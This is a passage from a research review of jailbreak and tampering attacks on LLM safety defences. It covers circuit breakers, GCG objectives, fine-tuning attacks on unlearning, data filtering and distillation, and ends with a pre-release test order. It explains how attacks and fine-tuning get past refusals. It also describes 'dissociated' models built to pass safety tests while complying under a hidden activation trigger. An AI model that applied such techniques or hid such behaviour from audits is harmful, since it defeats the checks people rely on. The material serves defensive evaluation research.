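Circuit breakers do resist multi-turn attacks when their training data includes conversations, so the original failure came more from the training data than from the loss. SFT did equally well on Llama-3. On the other two models, circuit breakers stopped more attacks than SFT without refusing more harmless requests, so the activation loss has a modest advantage over SFT. DPO let through more attacks than circuit breakers on every model, but it also refused fewer harmless requests.

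X-Boundary was nearly as robust as circuit breakers, with less than half the over-refusal. Its retain set includes borderline answers, which may account for part of the gain alongside the new loss term. Over-refusal on Llama-3 still rose from 9.4% to 14.8%.

The three attacks were standard, and none was adapted to these defences. One of them, ActorAttack, comes from the same earlier work as the training conversations, which may make it easier to resist. The results suggest that Lu and colleagues closed a known gap, but how well their defence would resist the next attack is as uncertain as it was for circuit breakers in June 2024.

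### Are circuit breakers attack-agnostic?

Zou and colleagues present circuit breakers as independent of any particular attack, and Li and colleagues call them attack-agnostic. But Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers, along with two defences against prompt injection, as training against existing attacks. They write that all three generate adversarial examples and train on them.

This describes the training data for circuit breakers poorly. That data contains no jailbreak prompts that an attacker had optimised, so R2D2 is a much better example of the category. Circuit breakers also performed strongly against prefilling and the suffix generator, so they generalise to attacks outside their data.

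Nasr and colleagues have a better case if the category means training on a fixed sample and hoping it covers future attacks. Circuit breakers need no examples of attacks, but they do need activations that resemble those during a successful attack. The original data supplied these only for short, single-turn exchanges. The term "attack-agnostic" describes only how developers build the defence, not how far the protection extends.

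The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the sample is at fault, developers can add conversations to it, as Lu and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when an optimiser searches for new attacks inside the training loop, and only against the type of attack it searches over. Latent adversarial training includes such a search, but people still broke it on 75.4% of requests. Its optimiser makes small changes to the activations on short prompts, and a long conversation may change them far more or in other directions. Even with such a search, developers still have to decide which situations the training should cover.

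### What the attacker optimises

Attackers face much the same choice of objective as developers. The standard version of GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a fixed phrase, usually one that agrees to help. This token objective can be met without producing any harm. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG raised the probability of the desired opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

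They replaced this objective with one based on meaning, which rewards any answer that a judge model classifies as harmful. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests for GCG and for PGD, another gradient-based search.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, meaning | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
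| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% | Not tested | Not tested |

The objective based on meaning did better in every comparison, though only slightly for PGD on Llama 2. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all of the fixed-opening attacks, but the meaning-based attack succeeded on almost a quarter of requests. They still gave substantial protection in this test, since the success rate against the undefended model was 73%.

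The 23% is the figure to compare with 2%, although the paper's summary gives a larger increase, from 2% to 50%. The 50% covers only requests on which the ordinary attack had already succeeded against the undefended Llama 3, and the attacker started from harmful answers that model had given. Geisler and colleagues also note that the rerouted model's answers often began to stutter towards the end, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

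An attack that optimises a judge's score can raise it by producing responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. GCG used the same HarmBench judge to guide the search and score the results, and the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* singles it out as a likely case of this error. Some of the gain may therefore be false positives, and a separate judge or a manual check would show how much.

Attackers without access to a model's gradients often develop an attack on an open model (the source) and hope that it also works on the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) attributes many failed transfers, both of GCG strings and of prompts written by another language model, to the target still recognising the harmful intent. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, report that transfer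 depends on how strongly an attack works on the source and on how similarly the two models represent the same text. Training the source to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts made attacks transfer better. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't rule out gradient-based attacks, even if the model never answers a harmful question while the attacker prepares.

Angell and colleagues show that similar activations help an attack to transfer, but not that an attacker should optimise activations directly. None of these experiments compares prompts optimised for their effect on the target model's activations with prompts optimised to produce fixed tokens. Schwinn and Geisler's attack sets the embeddings directly, but it also has a fixed target text, so it is still unknown whether attacks with activation-based objectives succeed or transfer more often. Developers of activation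 defences have particular reason to run this comparison, because the conversations that defeated circuit breakers shifted the activations towards harmless text without any optimiser.

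## Testing when others can change the weights

The attackers in the previous section did not change the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and its only protection is what is already in its weights. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also retrain a model, within the provider's limits. The provider can screen their data and retest the finished model, although some attackers write training data that gets past the screening.

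If others can retrain a model that gives no harmful answers, testers also need to find out whether it lacks the capability or whether training has only suppressed it. A suppressed capability can return after retraining on a handful of examples, but an attacker needs more data to teach the model a missing one.

### How much comes back, and at what cost

Evaluators test for suppression with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the protected model and see how much of the capability returns. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions, $A_1$ the accuracy after protection and $A_2$ the accuracy after the attack, the share recovered is

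$$R = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{A_0 - A_1}$$

A second measure is the cost of recovery in examples, training steps, tokens or money.

The share recovered, $R$, can mislead when methods leave the model with different accuracies before the attack. Suppose the original model scores 70%. One method lowers this to 25%, and an attack raises it to 55%, so $R$ is 67%. Another method lowers it only to 45%, and the attack raises it to 60%, so $R$ is 60%. The second method looks more robust but leaves the attacker with a more accurate model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares accuracy after the attack among models with nearly the same accuracy before it.

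### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They then tried five input attacks, including GCG and a handwritten prompt, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed activations, one pruned the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

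| Method | Loss on hazardous text applies to | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Tokens | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| ELM | Tokens | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| TAR | Tokens, after simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Tokens, with projected activations | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
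| RMU | Activations | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | Activations, under perturbation | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Activations, plus a small token term | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | Activations | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |

The unlearning score is the drop in hazardous knowledge minus the loss of general ability, all divided by the largest possible drop. A model that guesses on the hazardous questions and keeps its general ability scores 1. Che and colleagues calculated the score before any attack, and it is a poor guide to how well a model resists tampering. Rerouting had the best score, and input attacks raised its accuracy on the hazardous questions by only two points, but tampering raised it to within four points of the original model's. TAR resisted tampering best, but models trained with TAR or gradient difference often failed to write fluent text.

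Without those two, tampering restored accuracy to 64% and 71% for the token methods and to between 57% and 66% for the activation methods. Activation losses did slightly better, mostly because of RMU. LoRA adapters may also explain the difference, since the three methods trained through them (gradient difference, ELM and rerouting) had the highest accuracies after tampering. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here, although it had in the earlier two-example test.

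Fine-tuning was especially effective. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text can hardly teach a model hazardous virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Some of the gain could be test-taking skill, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions. But the best attacks on most methods scored well above that. Che and colleagues state that they fine-tuned for at most 16 steps, but their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50. All of these runs take much less compute than GCG.

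### What tampering predicts about attacks through text

Fine-tuning attacks are also informative for a developer who keeps the weights private. Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with input attacks on 65 models, mostly checkpoints from different stages of unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning attack therefore gives a reasonable, cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. A prompt could still extract more, though, and all 65 models came from the same original model.

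Milder tampering was better for ranking models. The success of perturbing activations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text correlated with the success of input attacks. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated clearly with the success of the private attack. On a different set of biology questions, tampering predicted little. Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of Llama-3, eight of them trained to refuse, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than input attacks. Nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

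### Refusals under a wider search

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place by design, so tampering should undo it easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched for the best settings for each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. Without this limit, the search could select settings that raised a model's harmfulness score but ruined the model. Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18% that way, which might leave it of little use to an attacker.

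Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness under at least one attack, including versions of Llama-3-8B with rerouting, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues. The triplet-loss version averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it did somewhat better than the undefended model (0.26 compared with 0.35), which could matter to a company whose customers have no harmful intent. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct was also vulnerable, reaching 0.93 in a smaller test after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

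Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A fine-tuning service that screens its customers' data might face a similar attack. Booster, which trains a model to be less sensitive to harmful data, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it for this attack. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with either of the defences they had tuned. A defence that is useful in a fine-tuning service can therefore do very little to protect a publicly released model.

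### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training includes simulated attacks by fine-tuning in the developer's own training. TAR simulates one at each update and trains the model to stay safe after it. Simulating a long attack for every update takes too much compute, so TAR trains the model against short ones.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method, PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then reuses that change for many defence updates, with the loss

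$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary token loss on safe answers. The idea resembles latent adversarial training, with the disturbance applied to the weights instead of the activations. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, after an attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on one of three harmful data sets.

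| Developer's training | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The 67.5% reduction in the paper's summary, measured against the second-best method, applies only to the first column. In the third column, the reduction is about 6%. The third column is the better guide to safety after release because an attacker can choose the data set.

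TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning here, while Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. The TAR model they tested was also much less capable, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with 45% for the undefended model. Such differences are common in this field. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic tampering tests among the field's unsolved problems.

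### Leaving the knowledge out

Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, a developer can keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to return some flagged documents to the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

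The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

Circuit breakers did better when the information came from outside the model. When the test included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it to answer well, but adding circuit breakers largely prevented this. The combination also resisted few-example prompts and perturbed activations better than filtering alone. An activation loss can therefore add protection that filtering lacks, because it interferes with how the model processes a subject, whatever the source of the information. None of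 the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, so this extra protection matters most while the developer still controls the weights.

Running ten thousand steps is fairly cheap. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $170 at $5 per processor-hour. The hourly rate comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which estimates that one full fine-tuning run on a filtered model of protein sequences costs about $50. Finding suitable data may be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing.

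The advantage of filtering also depends on how the developer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), undoing a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU on a model with 1.8 billion weights, while undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Both gaps grew with the size of the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the data and also used gradient ascent, a token loss, during pretraining to make such text less likely. At 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as after filtering alone. The same kind of loss had failed when developers applied it after pretraining, so its timing seems to matter a great deal.

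O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote biology papers to contain false information and trained models on them, hoping to make relearning even harder. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite some attention weights without changing the model's outputs. This rewrite reversed which of two *Deep Ignorance* models recovered faster under attack, although no further data had been excluded from training. The result comes from particular runs with a limited attack budget, but it shows that the number of steps a model needs to relearn a capability depends partly on the attack. Evaluators should therefore try several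 attacks before concluding that a capability is gone.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can retain knowledge while behaving exactly as if it had never learned it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English model. A new model with random weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

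A token loss can at best make a model's outputs match their targets perfectly, so it can't guarantee that training removes a capability the model already has. Activation losses don't solve this problem either. The effects of RMU, which uses an activation loss, also faded quickly in the same experiments.

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied two token methods and RMU to models with unwanted skills, then distilled each result into a model with random weights. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. On arithmetic, RMU was worse than the better token method at removing multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction, and the model distilled from it was less robust.

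Distilling from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its scale. A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the old weights, which slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest, this method (UNDO) was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

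The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair data was only 0.015% as large as the original training data, which may explain the loss. Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could apply unlearning first at little extra cost.

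### The audit gap

The Korean experiment shows that models can produce identical outputs despite having learned different things. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that differ in safety in ways ordinary tests don't detect. They use the term "audit gap" for the distance between what ordinary tests certify and what an intervention can reach.

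Their "dissociated" models refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when someone adds a small, fixed vector to the activations at one middle layer. Training used token losses for both behaviours, a KL penalty for departing from the original model, and a weak activation loss that moved the internal state towards that of a harmful model. Ordinary tests did not consistently distinguish these models from their originals. A fixed probe trained on the original's activations also gave the original and dissociated models nearly the same scores.

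To measure the hidden weakness, Jiang and colleagues search for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model comply. They compare the harmlessness of the answer before ($S$) and after ($S'$):

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max(0,\, S - S')}{\log(1 + \lVert \delta \rVert) + 0.0001}$$

The Latent Vulnerability Score is the median of the scores for many prompts. If harmlessness on one prompt falls by 3 points under a perturbation of length 9, that prompt's score is 3 / 2.30, or about 1.3. If the same fall takes a length of 99, the score is about 0.65. A model that already gives harmful answers scores near zero because its harmlessness can't fall much further, so the measure only makes sense alongside ordinary tests.

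Each cell below gives the original model first and the dissociated one second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, no attack | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful answers, optimised perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Average fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

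The search for a perturbation did not use the vector from training, so the second row measures more than a memorised response. Random perturbations of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. The dissociated Llama was also more vulnerable to attacks through text. GCG succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against it and 16% against the original.

The last row is less alarming for a public release than it looks, because the ordinary models also gave way within 25 steps of retraining. The latent tests are more useful to a developer who wants to know which layer is weak, or whether a model that refuses everything is close to complying. The researchers built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them.

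Jiang and colleagues audited five released models and found no weakness in a rerouted Llama-3-8B under any intervention they tried. A larger search by Hossain and colleagues did break a rerouted Llama-3-8B, so passing this audit doesn't establish tamper resistance.

### Detecting altered safety training

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether an earlier user has weakened its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces a tool from Google that measures how far a model's activations on harmful content are from its activations on harmless content. The tool classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly, or 71%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%.

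The tool's main test catches models without safety training and some abliterated ones. Other abliterated models keep the separation but have a different refusal direction, so a second check compares that direction with a reference. Neither check detects fine-tuning that leaves the separation and the refusal direction intact, and one model fine-tuned this way complied with 97% of harmful requests. The tool might also wrongly flag a safe model trained with INSEP, which reduces the separation on purpose.

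Activations might also help a developer judge an unlearned model before release. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports geometric measures of activations that correlate with how well attacks recover unlearned knowledge. For now, these measures are better for choosing which models to attack first than for replacing the attacks.

### A test order before release

Nobody can take back published weights, so a developer should judge a model that fails these tests as if it had no safeguards. The tests below are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most, and the developer can stop at the first serious failure.

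1. Decide in advance how much recovered capability, at what cost to the attacker, would stop the release. Also set a limit on how much general ability an attacked model may lose before the result no longer counts.
2. Run the ordinary tests of harmful answers, over-refusal and general ability. For hazardous knowledge, score written answers as well as multiple choice.
3. Fine-tune on harmless text, including text from neighbouring subjects, and prune some weights. If hazardous knowledge returns, training had only suppressed it.
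4. Fine-tune briefly on harmful data, through LoRA and on all the weights. Search for effective settings for this model, and record capability after each few steps.
5. Perturb the activations at several layers, with random perturbations of the same size as a control. If the model's safety rests on refusal, test abliteration too.
6. If the model has held up, fine-tune it for thousands of steps and report the cost in money. Where possible, run the same attack on a similar model that never saw the hazardous material.
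7. Give the fine-tuned model documents or a search tool and test it again.
8. Have a team that did not build the defence repeat the attacks with its own data and methods.
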